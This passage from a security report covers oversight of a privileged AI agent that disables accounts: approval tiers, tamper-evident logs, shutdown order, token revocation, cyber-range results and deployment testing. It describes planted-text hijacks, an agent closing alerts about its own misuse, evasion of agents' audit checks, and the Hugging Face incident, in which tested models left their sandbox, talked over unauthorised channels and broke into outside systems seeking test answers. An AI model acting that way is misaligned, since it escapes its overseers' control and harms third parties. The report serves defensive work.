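Supporters of full autonomy can argue that approval often comes too late. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) reports that attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and deploy them at scale. In the three *PocketAgents* trials where GPT-4o-mini faced data theft, the whole run took 224 seconds on average and ended with seven infected machines. An analyst who needed five minutes to wake up and read the request would have missed the entire attack. These trials were scripted simulations, but the fastest intrusions CrowdStrike investigated were even quicker. The figures on fatigue strengthen the argument, because if approvers notice only a small share of bad requests, approval adds delay but little safety.

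The usual reply is that only reversible actions should run unattended. ASD's advice on agents in cyber defence recommends starting with lower-risk uses and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners, goes further and advises planning deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

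The rule suits the account-response agent fairly well, because revoking a session or disabling an account is easy to reverse and credential resets can wait until morning.

Reversibility is still an incomplete test. If the agent disables the night dispatcher's account at 02:10, the lorries may stand in the yard until somebody restores it, and those hours can't be recovered. An outsider who learned to provoke such lockouts could use the company's defence to stop its deliveries. A rule that only requires account changes to be reversible would also let the agent close a true alert, because closing an alert doesn't change any account.

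The company could therefore set the limits by consequence as well as by reversibility:

| Step | What happens at 02:10 | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one user's sessions | The agent acts | Nobody |
| Disable one ordinary account | The agent acts if directory records support it and the cap allows | Nobody |
| Disable the account of someone on night duty | The agent revokes the sessions and asks | On-call analyst |
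| Reset credentials | Waits until morning | One analyst |
| Close a high-risk alert | Goes to a person | On-call analyst |
| Use administrator rights | The agent asks, and the broker waits | Two people |

Delay is most dangerous in the last row, because an intruder in an administrator's account can do the most damage per minute, and waking two people gives the intruder several minutes. The company accepts that delay because a mistaken or manipulated agent with the same rights could lock out everyone able to repair the damage. For ordinary accounts, the balance between delay and mistakes is less certain, since none of these studies measured how often an agent disables the wrong employee's account. The company's own record of refused requests would be better evidence than these studies for moving a step from one row to another.

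## Recording, stopping and undoing what the agent did

The company also needs a record of the requests it accepted so that analysts can find out what the agent did, decide whether to stop it, and repair any damage.

### What a record of one action contains

The directory's log doesn't show why the service principal disabled the clerk's account. A more useful record would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the clerk's account | Program that writes it |
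|---|---|---|
| Agent | Account-response agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Agent's program |
| Acting for | The rule for password-spraying alerts | Broker |
| Evidence read | The sign-in and audit records, as the model received them | Agent's program |
| Proposed action | Disable account, the clerk's identifier, the alert number | Broker |
| Approval | None required for an ordinary account | Broker |
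| Credential used | The broker's service principal and the token's identifier | Broker |
| Result | Account disabled at 02:12, from the directory's response | Broker |

If an analyst had delegated the request, her name would be in the second row. The evidence has to be the exact text the model received, because an investigator may need to find a planted sentence in it. That text contains personal data, so few people should be able to open it. Pirch and colleagues also propose logging permission checks, access to credentials and changes to the agent's memory.

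Entra's audit log has a field that identifies agents. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. But the company's broker runs under an ordinary service principal, so a search on this field would probably miss the changes the broker makes to accounts. Only the broker's own record can show which agent requested each change.

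Keeping two logs also lets defenders check that each change the directory attributes to the broker matches one entry in the broker's record. A change without a match suggests that somebody has stolen the broker's credential and is calling the directory directly.

### Logs the agent cannot rewrite

An intruder who controls the agent will want to remove the evidence. An append-only log accepts new records but refuses to change or delete old ones. A tamper-evident log reveals changes, usually by linking the records with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

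hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every fingerprint from 40 onwards, which they can do if they control the whole log. The company therefore copies the latest fingerprint to a separate system every few minutes. A rewritten log won't match the copy, although records added since the last copy can still be changed without detection.

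Nobody can tell from either kind of log whether a record was true when a program wrote it. An intruder who compromised the agent's program could write false records, so the broker and the directory need to keep their own.

Many agents lack basic protection for their logs. Pirch and colleagues gained write access to the log files of three of the four open-source agents they tested, counting an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. They recommend that only the program around the model should write to the log. For an agent with privileged identity access, the log store should also belong to a separate identity, and neither the agent nor the broker should have permission to delete from it. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over either program can also change or delete the record of what it did.

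### Who did it, and why

Attribution establishes which identity carried out an action, and explanation establishes why. The log is fairly reliable for attribution, although it records calls made with a stolen credential under the service principal the credential belongs to. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could record both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way. Tamper-evident storage can show that the stored reason is the one the model wrote, but not that it is the real reason for the action.

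A model's stated reason is weak evidence because the model generates it like any other text, and it may not match what led to the decision. It may also repeat an attacker's false diagnosis. An investigator can still check the claims in it. For example, if the agent wrote that the clerk's phone was new, the investigator can check this against the directory's record of registered devices.

The investigator can also run the model again on the recorded text with one item removed. If the agent disables the clerk's account in all 20 runs with a certain ticket but in only 3 of 20 without it, the ticket influenced the decision, even if the agent didn't mention it when giving its reason. This test needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have since withdrawn.

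### When the agent has power over its overseers

The account-response agent reads the audit log that would also record its own misuse. Suppose a thief uses the broker's credential to reset a clerk's password, and the log system raises an alert. The agent may recognise the broker's name, assume the reset was routine and close the alert. If the agent itself makes a mistake, it may also repeat that mistake when it reviews the resulting complaint.

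If the six analysts who supervise the agent are not among the 15 administrators, the agent can also disable and reset their accounts. A thief with the broker's credential could then reset two analysts' passwords and second factors, sign in as both, and approve his own request for administrator rights. The two-person rule would not stop him, because both approvals would come from valid accounts.

The company's graph of reachable authority could miss this path, because each arrow in the graph starts from a single account and the thief needs two together. The company therefore has to list its approvers separately and exclude both them and anyone who can shut the agent down from the agent's reach in the directory. With that exclusion in place, the agent can't contain an intruder in an analyst's account, so a person has to do it, even at night.

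A fixed rule in the log system should send every alert about the agent, the broker or the log store to a person. An audit feature inside the agent can't replace this rule. Pirch and colleagues evaded the audit in both agents where they could test one. In OpenClaw, the checker searched for a risky programming command but missed it if the code was formatted slightly differently.

### Shutting down the account-response agent

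At 02:40, the comparison of the two logs finds six password resets that the broker never recorded. The on-call analyst concludes that someone else has the broker's credential. She shuts the system down in this order:

1. She stops new tasks by turning off the agent's trigger and setting the broker to refuse every change.
2. She revokes the tokens that the agent and the broker already hold.
3. She disables their identities, so that nobody can obtain new tokens with the same credentials.
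4. She looks for credentials and accounts that the agent, or someone using its identities, has created.
5. She restores the accounts that were wrongly disabled or reset.

The first step stops the agent from making more changes while she works, but it doesn't stop the thief, who isn't using the broker. The company should send new alerts to the analysts, since the agent is no longer containing attacks. It should also save the text the agent is working from before anyone closes the program, because some of it may exist only in memory.

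Step 3 needs to follow step 2 within seconds. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), an administrator can mark a service principal as compromised, which revokes its access if its tokens support early revocation. A thief who still has the credential could then sign in again unless the company has also disabled the service principal or blocked risky ones. For human users, Microsoft's instructions, revised in June 2026, reverse the order, so the administrator blocks new sign-ins before revoking sessions.

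Agent identities under one blueprint share a credential, and a blueprint can have up to 250 identities in each customer's directory, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). The analyst therefore has to disable the blueprints and the broker's service principal as well as the agent's own identity. If other organisations use the same blueprint, their agents may fail too, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

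Microsoft also offers a policy that blocks every agent identity in the directory from obtaining tokens. It would stop the company's other agents but not the broker, which isn't registered as an agent. Microsoft recommends testing such policies in report-only mode first, so the company has to prepare them before an incident.

Somebody has to be available to do all this. Under the rules that Entra Diff summarises, an agent's sponsor (a person responsible for it) can disable the agent but can't re-enable it. This is sensible because a needless stop is usually easier to repair than a premature restart.

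During an investigation, disabling agent identities is better than deleting them. Microsoft keeps deleted agent identities for 30 days, but when an administrator deletes a blueprint, the identities under it may take hours or days to disappear. Once they do, an administrator can only restore them one at a time.

### Why a disabled identity can keep working

An access token can still work after the identity that obtained it has been removed, or after an elevation has ended. How long access continues depends on what the intruder holds. The security consultancy ERNW tested early revocation in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) by triggering events such as password resets, then sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one.

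| What the intruder holds | How long it may work after revocation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access token | Until it expires: one hour by default (Microsoft), or up to 90 minutes (ERNW) |
| Token that supports early revocation | Up to 15 minutes (Microsoft); mostly from a few seconds to 5 minutes in tests (ERNW) |
| An application's own session | Until the application ends it or it expires, since Entra can't revoke it directly (Microsoft) |

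SharePoint and Teams usually reacted within 40 seconds, while Exchange, which handles email, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the interface the broker uses, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW measured each case only three times and tested only users' tokens, so the times for a service principal may differ.

Early revocation also covers few services. ERNW found support in 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources it could check. Even where a service supports early revocation, the program requesting the token has to ask for it, and some of Microsoft's own programs didn't. An attacker with a stolen long-lived credential can request an ordinary token instead.

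For service principals, Microsoft supports early revocation only on requests to Microsoft Graph. This covers the broker's account changes if its developers opt in. Early revocation isn't available for managed identities, whose secrets Microsoft's cloud stores for a program. A company that chooses a managed identity to make theft harder therefore gives up a way to cut off a stolen token.

If the thief obtained an ordinary one-hour token at 02:44 and the analyst disabled the broker's service principal at 02:45, the thief could keep using the token until 03:44. That is long enough for a program to reset every account the broker has permission to reset, and the broker's hourly cap would not limit him.

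Restricting network locations in advance could shorten that hour. In ERNW's tests, services immediately rejected users' tokens when a request came from a forbidden address. Microsoft also supports location policies for service principals, so the company could allow the broker to connect only from the company's network. This would not stop an intruder who was already inside that network, or one with an ordinary token that the directory no longer needed to check.

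Removing the agent from a group is a poor emergency measure because, Microsoft warns, the change can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports that, in an older test, a token kept working for up to 24 hours after issue, although the tester had deleted the service principal of the app that used it. The company deploying the agent should also measure its own delays in a test directory.

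### Finding what the agent left behind

Disabling the agent's identities doesn't affect credentials that an intruder created with them. The analyst searches the directory's log from the earliest suspicious action onward for new secrets, new owners of service principals, newly registered second factors and new accounts. According to Microsoft, the log records a new agent identity as "add service principal", so she can't find one by searching the activity names for "agent". She also checks the blueprints for new secrets.

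She can then remove the suspicious credentials without cutting off everyone's access. Some services make this easier than others. In August 2026, GitHub introduced a way to revoke all credentials of one type during an incident (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). Previously, its emergency controls revoked all of a user's credentials at once.

Analysts should take the list of accounts to restore from the directory's log, not from the agent's summary. They shouldn't re-enable every account on the list, because some of the agent's lockouts were probably correct and reversing those would let an intruder back in. They should first restore access for the people needed for the recovery, then for staff on night duty, and confirm each person's identity by phone.

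Re-enabling an account restores access after a delay, which Microsoft says is typically 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange.

### Emergency accounts

An emergency account is an administrator account that a company keeps for when its normal administrators can't sign in. It would let the company regain access in the earlier example, where the agent locked out all 15 administrators, but only if the agent can't disable the account or reset its credentials. The company has to enforce these limits in the directory and make sure that no temporary administrator right given to the broker overrides them.

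An emergency account must not depend on the systems it is meant to rescue. Microsoft advises companies to keep emergency access to cloud services separate from emergency access to their own servers, so that a failure in one doesn't block the other. For the same reason, the distribution company should not store the emergency account's credentials in a vault that an administrator opens with her ordinary account. The company should have at least two emergency accounts, held by different people, in case one fails or its holder is unreachable.

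Emergency access accounts have standing privilege, which makes them valuable to an attacker. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends testing them every quarter, changing their credentials every 90 days or as soon as staff change, and investigating every use. Alerts for their sign-ins should go to a person, because the account-response agent could easily mistake a 03:00 sign-in from a rarely used administrator account for an intrusion.

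### How completely each action can be undone

Restoring a setting doesn't always undo the harm. The table sorts the agent's actions from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Action | How the company reverses it | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a user's sessions | The user signs in again | A few minutes, and perhaps unsaved work |
| Disable an ordinary account | An analyst re-enables it | Working hours and missed deliveries |
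| Reset credentials | An analyst phones the user, who sets a new password and registers a second factor again | The old credentials and both people's time |
| Disable an administrator's account | Another administrator or an emergency account re-enables it | Time during an attack, when administrators are most needed |
| Close a true alert | An analyst reopens it | Money or data the intruder has already taken |
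| Read logs and directory records | Nothing reverses it | The confidentiality of anything that leaks |

The last row matters because companies often treat read-only access as harmless. Once a thief has an employee's sign-in history, an analyst can't undo the theft by deleting the agent's copy.

The table has to change when the agent gains new tools. Microsoft's steps for cutting off a compromised user include resetting the user's devices to factory settings, and Microsoft warns that nobody can recover the data afterwards. If the developers gave the agent that tool, a mistaken diagnosis could destroy an employee's only copy of a file. The company should require a person's approval for every wipe, even though the agent can disable the same employee's account without approval.

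## How defensive deployment differs from offensive-capability evaluation

A company choosing a model for its agent will find very little published data on how often models wrongly disable accounts, but a great deal on how well they hack. The hacking data comes from offensive-capability evaluations, which test how far a model can get in attacking computer systems when evaluators ask it to and equip it to do so. The company can learn more from these evaluations about its attackers than about its own agent.

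### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The simplest offensive tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

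Each challenge tests one skill, whereas an intruder in a real company has to combine many skills across several machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with computers, services and weaknesses to exploit. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how a run works:

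1. The evaluators place the model in a standard agent loop and give it Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools.
2. They give it the goal of stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.
3. The model explores the network, exploits weaknesses, steals credentials and moves from one machine to another.
4. The evaluators record how many of the 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, the model completes before it succeeds or uses up its budget.

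The budget is up to 100 million tokens, meaning the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not access tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network because the model starts with a foothold, nobody is watching for it, and it isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. By contrast, an hour of password spraying at the distribution company woke an analyst.

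AISI has since added two more ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial machinery, and Zero Energy simulates a better-protected company. The table combines the April results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
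| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
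| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish models of similar skill. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer attacks in about a quarter of ten-run tests, and six or more in another quarter. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, where the earlier one got stuck in the office-network part of the range, and this is better evidence of improvement.

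### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the range's security design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range had no route planted for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, and automated protection software on the computers.

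The models started with no login credentials and had to recover the stored form of the password for a privileged identity, the built-in Administrator account of the research department's Windows network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026).

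Several conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. A network misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The range had no cloud identity provider, so the results don't directly measure attacks on a directory such as Entra ID.

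AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could improve on them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The two statements are compatible because AISI is describing skill in an undefended range, while Haigh is describing success against defenders who respond.

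The models may have improved least at evasion. The evaluation company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI published its Zero Energy results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with AISI's results, but the two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened". RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such evaluations, which would give a clearer answer.

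In its threat model, the distribution company should use these results to rate how easy each attack is. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, and he advises treating risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The company rated the theft of its agent's credential as unlikely because the theft takes a skilled intruder, and it should now raise that rating to at least medium. The rating for the failure involving the employee on a business trip stays the same because that failure needs no attacker.

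### What developers' cyber thresholds decide

Developers use offensive evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the highest cyber level, Critical, if it can do either of two things without human help: (1) develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or (2) plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

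OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical. In August 2026 it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed that designation in September. AISI's later tests supported a Critical designation for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

The designation affects how OpenAI releases a model and what the model refuses to do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and both measures make the model less useful to criminals.

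OpenAI's thresholds concern what someone could do with a model's skill, not what access a customer should give an agent. A company could connect a model below the High level to a service principal that can reset every password in the directory, and no threshold would prevent it. It could also give a Critical model read-only access to a few logs. Much of the risk from the account-response agent comes from the permissions that the company grants.

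### The two assessments side by side

An assessment of a defensive deployment has to cover the product as the customer uses it. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for a person. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's design made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a hijack of the agent in an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

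Testers might have dismissed those vulnerabilities if they had examined only the software, and would have missed them if they had examined only the model. A cyber range could not have revealed them either, because it measures how well the model can attack rather than how well the product resists attack.

| | Offensive-capability evaluation | Assessment of a defensive deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How far can this model get in an attack? | How much harm can this agent do or prevent in this company? |
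| Unit tested | A model with a standard set of attack tools | The model, its tools, the broker, the directory's permissions and the people who approve actions |
| Permissions | Few at the start; the model has to gain more | Valid rights over accounts from the first call |
| Safeguards | Often off, to measure the model's full ability | On, as in daily use |
| Adversary | The model | Outsiders, thieves and malicious operators; the agent's own errors also count |
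| Measure of success | Steps or whole attacks completed | Intruders contained, employees wrongly locked out, hijack rate, time to recover |
| Cost of a wrong answer | A developer releases a dangerous model too widely, or restricts a useful one for no reason | An intruder stays in the network, employees can't work, or the company loses control of its directory |

Some work falls between offensive-capability evaluation and defensive deployment. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Ho) presents a pilot benchmark for authorised attack tests on business systems. The benchmark covers both what the model finds and whether it keeps the systems running. This is closer to what a defender needs, although the model still plays the attacker.

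### Is a strong attacker unfit for defence?

A security manager who reads the Zero Energy results might decide to keep GPT-6.2 Astra away from the company's directory. The reasoning would rest on four premises:

1. The model can break into a protected network.
2. In a defensive job, it will sometimes turn that skill against the company.
3. The company's controls will not hold it.
4. A model with less attacking skill would be a safer choice.

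AISI's results support the claim that the model can break in, at least under test conditions.

Offensive-capability results provide no evidence about how often the model would turn against the company deploying it, because it attacked on the evaluators' instructions. Other tests bear on this, with mixed results. Some newer models are rarely hijacked by planted text, but GPT-6 Astra went out of scope more often than its predecessor in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks. The company needs both kinds of result for the model it is considering.

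Whether the controls work depends on which tools the agent has. The account-response agent may send the broker only three fields. Its model can't express an exploit in those fields, however well it understands Windows networks, provided the broker rejects everything else. The manager's worry would be justified if the developers let the same model run any command on a machine inside the network.

The last premise leaves out what the company loses by using a weaker model, since knowing how attacks work can help a defender. AISI ran several frontier models against its own staging environment, which has the same defences as its live systems, and every model found problems worth fixing. The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with several models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to CyberScoop, it then published 26 vulnerability notices covering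 75 issues, whereas it usually publishes fewer than five a month.

Finding flaws in software is a different job from judging whether a clerk's sign-in is genuine. The security vendor Simbian built a benchmark for defensive work from real telemetry, and SecurityBrief reports that current frontier models fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders. Simbian sells into this market, but its result is still a reason not to choose a defensive model by its score on offensive tests.

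The manager's conclusion therefore holds for an agent with open-ended tools and a poor record of staying within its limits. For an agent restricted to a fixed list of actions, the model's hacking skill matters much less than how accurately it reads alerts.

### Is a weak attacker safe with privileged access?

An agent with administrator rights can do serious harm without being good at hacking. A company overlooks this if it concludes that it can safely give a small model those rights because the model can't complete any cyber range. This inference is more dangerous than the opposite one because it seems cautious.

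Most of the steps in a range are ways of gaining access that a privileged agent already has. Suppose an attack has n steps, and the model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the attack is

pⁿ

A weak model with a 70% chance of completing each step would complete a 32-step attack about once in 90,000 attempts. If it started with credentials that let it skip 31 of the steps, it would succeed 70% of the time. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but starting near the end has the same effect.

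Disabling an account through the directory is a one-step attack, and an agent without an hourly cap can repeat it for nearly the whole staff. Meta's recovery assistant handed over Instagram accounts without exploiting anything. In Shah's tests, Llama 3.3 obeyed most of the planted commands, which it only had to copy.

A low score may also understate what the model can do. In its tests of shorter tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it says this limit understates what recent models can achieve. A model can also change while keeping the same name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one could not. If a provider updates the model behind an agent, an earlier score may describe a version the company no longer uses.

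Attack skill matters once someone has hijacked the agent. A skilled model can add arrows to the company's graph of reachable authority by finding unrecorded software flaws. In Zero Energy, the models had no login credentials, so a graph based on permissions alone would have shown almost nothing within their reach. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's earlier progress. A hijacked agent could similarly use an old compromise that the company never fully cleaned up.

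| What the hijacked agent can use | With little attack skill | With great attack skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action list, ordinary accounts, hourly cap | It disables up to 20 accounts an hour | The same number, perhaps better chosen to hurt the company |
| Right to reset any account | It takes over an administrator's account if the attacker spells out the steps | It can work out the steps from a general goal |
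| Any command on a machine inside the network | It runs the commands the attacker supplies | It can look for new flaws and reach systems that its permissions don't cover |

The columns differ little in the first row and greatly in the last. A company that wants to use a highly skilled model can therefore remove much of the added risk by taking away general-purpose tools and limiting which systems the agent's machine can connect to. Choosing a weaker model while keeping broad permissions leaves the company exposed to anyone who can supply the commands.

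### The Hugging Face incident

Evaluators who give a skilled model attack tools and a network connection are themselves running a risky deployment. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks inside its own research systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The models were running under reduced safeguards, and several boundaries failed:

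- The test environment should have had no internet connection, but the models gained one.
- The agents communicated through channels that nobody had authorised.
- The models compromised parts of the research infrastructure that OpenAI's tests shared with other work.
- They then gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face and other outside organisations.

OpenAI also missed or did not follow up on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an account of the company's technical report, dates the behaviour to more than two months before the breach.

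Nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking in its datasets for answers to the test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. An evaluator can't assume that an agent will stay inside a test just because the task seems to give it no reason to leave.

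In its technical report, OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company made that assessment of its own product after the event, and detection alone doesn't stop an agent. Still, the claim illustrates a general problem with offensive evaluations. When evaluators reduce safeguards to see what a model can do, they remove a layer of protection that customers would have, so the test needs stronger isolation than an ordinary product would.

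Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't show what the company should have noticed in May or June.

OpenAI plans to tighten network access, confine the programs that models run, test its defences regularly and centralise its incident response. A company deploying an agent with privileged access needs much the same measures. The model most responsible was similar in scale to one that later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Models of similar scale may differ in skill, but evaluators would be unwise to relax containment just because a model can't solve the hardest range.

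In its own July incident, AISI found that agents had acted on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

### Stronger models for vetted defenders

Safeguards that stop criminals from getting help with attacks can also hinder defenders, who may need to analyse malware or prove that a flaw is real. Developers have responded with programmes that give selected organisations access to more capable or less restricted models.

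OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, bases access on identity verification, trust and accountability, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. The programme's members include banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security companies such as CrowdStrike and SpecterOps. Qubit reports that OpenAI also requires separate verification for cybersecurity uses of the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

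Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which Palo Alto Networks was a launch partner. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the project as an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. It also notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Taking part in such a programme therefore does not prove that its model is better than one available elsewhere.

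These programmes check who the customer is and, to some extent, what the customer intends to do. That makes sense for a developer trying to keep a powerful model away from criminals. But a bank can pass every identity check and still connect the model to a service principal with far too much authority. The customer has to decide which accounts the agent can change, who approves its actions, where it keeps its credentials and how to shut it down. Verification also doesn't protect against text that an attacker plants in a legitimate customer's logs for the model to read.

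A less restricted model may even make a hijack worse. Defenders obtain it because it refuses less, so it may also refuse less when an attacker's text tells it to help with an intrusion. None of the published tests described here measures this effect, but the company can limit it by giving such a model no power over accounts.

Privacy may also affect the choice. The account-response agent reads employees' sign-in histories, so the company might want zero data retention, where the provider deletes the company's data as soon as the model has answered. VPN Central reports that OpenAI may restrict some capabilities for customers with this arrangement, because it can't see how they are using the model. The company would then have to choose between having its logs deleted immediately and getting the least restricted model.

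An ordinary model with its safeguards on should be enough for the account-response agent, because reading sign-in records and disabling accounts requires no help with exploits. The company could use a vetted model for a separate job, such as looking for flaws in the broker's code, under an identity that can read the code but not change anything.

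## Testing a deployment before it gets more authority

The distribution company has to test the account-response agent with whichever model it chooses, because published scores come from agents that had different tools and permissions and read other organisations' data.

### The whole system in a copy of the directory

The test has to include everything that affects what happens to an account: the model, its instructions and tools, the log system, the broker, the directory's permissions, and the analysts who answer approval requests. If engineers only grade the model's answers about some sign-in records, they may learn how often it mistakes a business trip for an intrusion, but not that the help-desk supervisor's group can be used to gain full control, or that the on-call analyst's phone mutes approval requests after midnight.

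The company therefore needs a second directory where damage is acceptable. Engineers copy the groups, roles, policies and permissions, and replace the 5,000 employees with invented ones. They should include some pairs of nearly identical names, because these can lead the agent to the wrong account. The log system sends the agent a mix of past alerts and attacks that testers stage. Analysts get the approval requests on their usual phones, including some requests at night.

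No credential from the test should work in the real directory, and the testers should confirm this by trying to use the credentials there. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation, but it had real internet access.

The test should also include ordinary work, because a filter that blocked every log record would stop every hijack but also keep the agent from doing its job. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how ten defences against planted text affected ordinary work. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A similar loss in the account-response agent could leave intrusions uncontained.

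### Five measures

| Measure | What the testers count | How they create the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack rate | Runs in which the agent carries out the planted action | They plant text in logs and tickets |
| Wrong targets | Changes to accounts that no intruder was using | They replay business trips and alerts with similar names |
| Missed attacks | Intrusions that the agent closes or fails to contain | They stage intrusions in the copied directory |
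| Harm before detection | Accounts wrongly changed before anyone notices | They send harmful requests to the broker and the directory |
| Time to revoke | Minutes from the decision to shut down until the directory refuses every call | They hold shutdown drills |

Under wrong targets, the testers should record whether the agent misjudged the evidence or confused two people, since the two failures need different controls.

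Missed intrusions are hard to count in live work because nobody knows about them. Suppose the agent closes 2,883 alerts in three months, and analysts recheck 300 of them at random, which takes about 15 hours. Even if they find nothing, the 95% confidence interval still allows for more than 30 missed intrusions among the closed alerts. The company expects only about 60 real intrusions in those three months, so the recheck can't rule out that the agent missed half of them. Staged intrusions are more informative because the testers know the right answer for each one.

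To measure harm before detection, the testers can replace the model with a short script that sends the broker the worst requests they can think of. The script shows what a completely hijacked model could do, however hard the real model is to hijack. A second test covers theft. The testers call the directory directly with the broker's credential, so the hourly cap doesn't apply, and the number of accounts they can change is roughly

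call rate × (time to detect + time to revoke)

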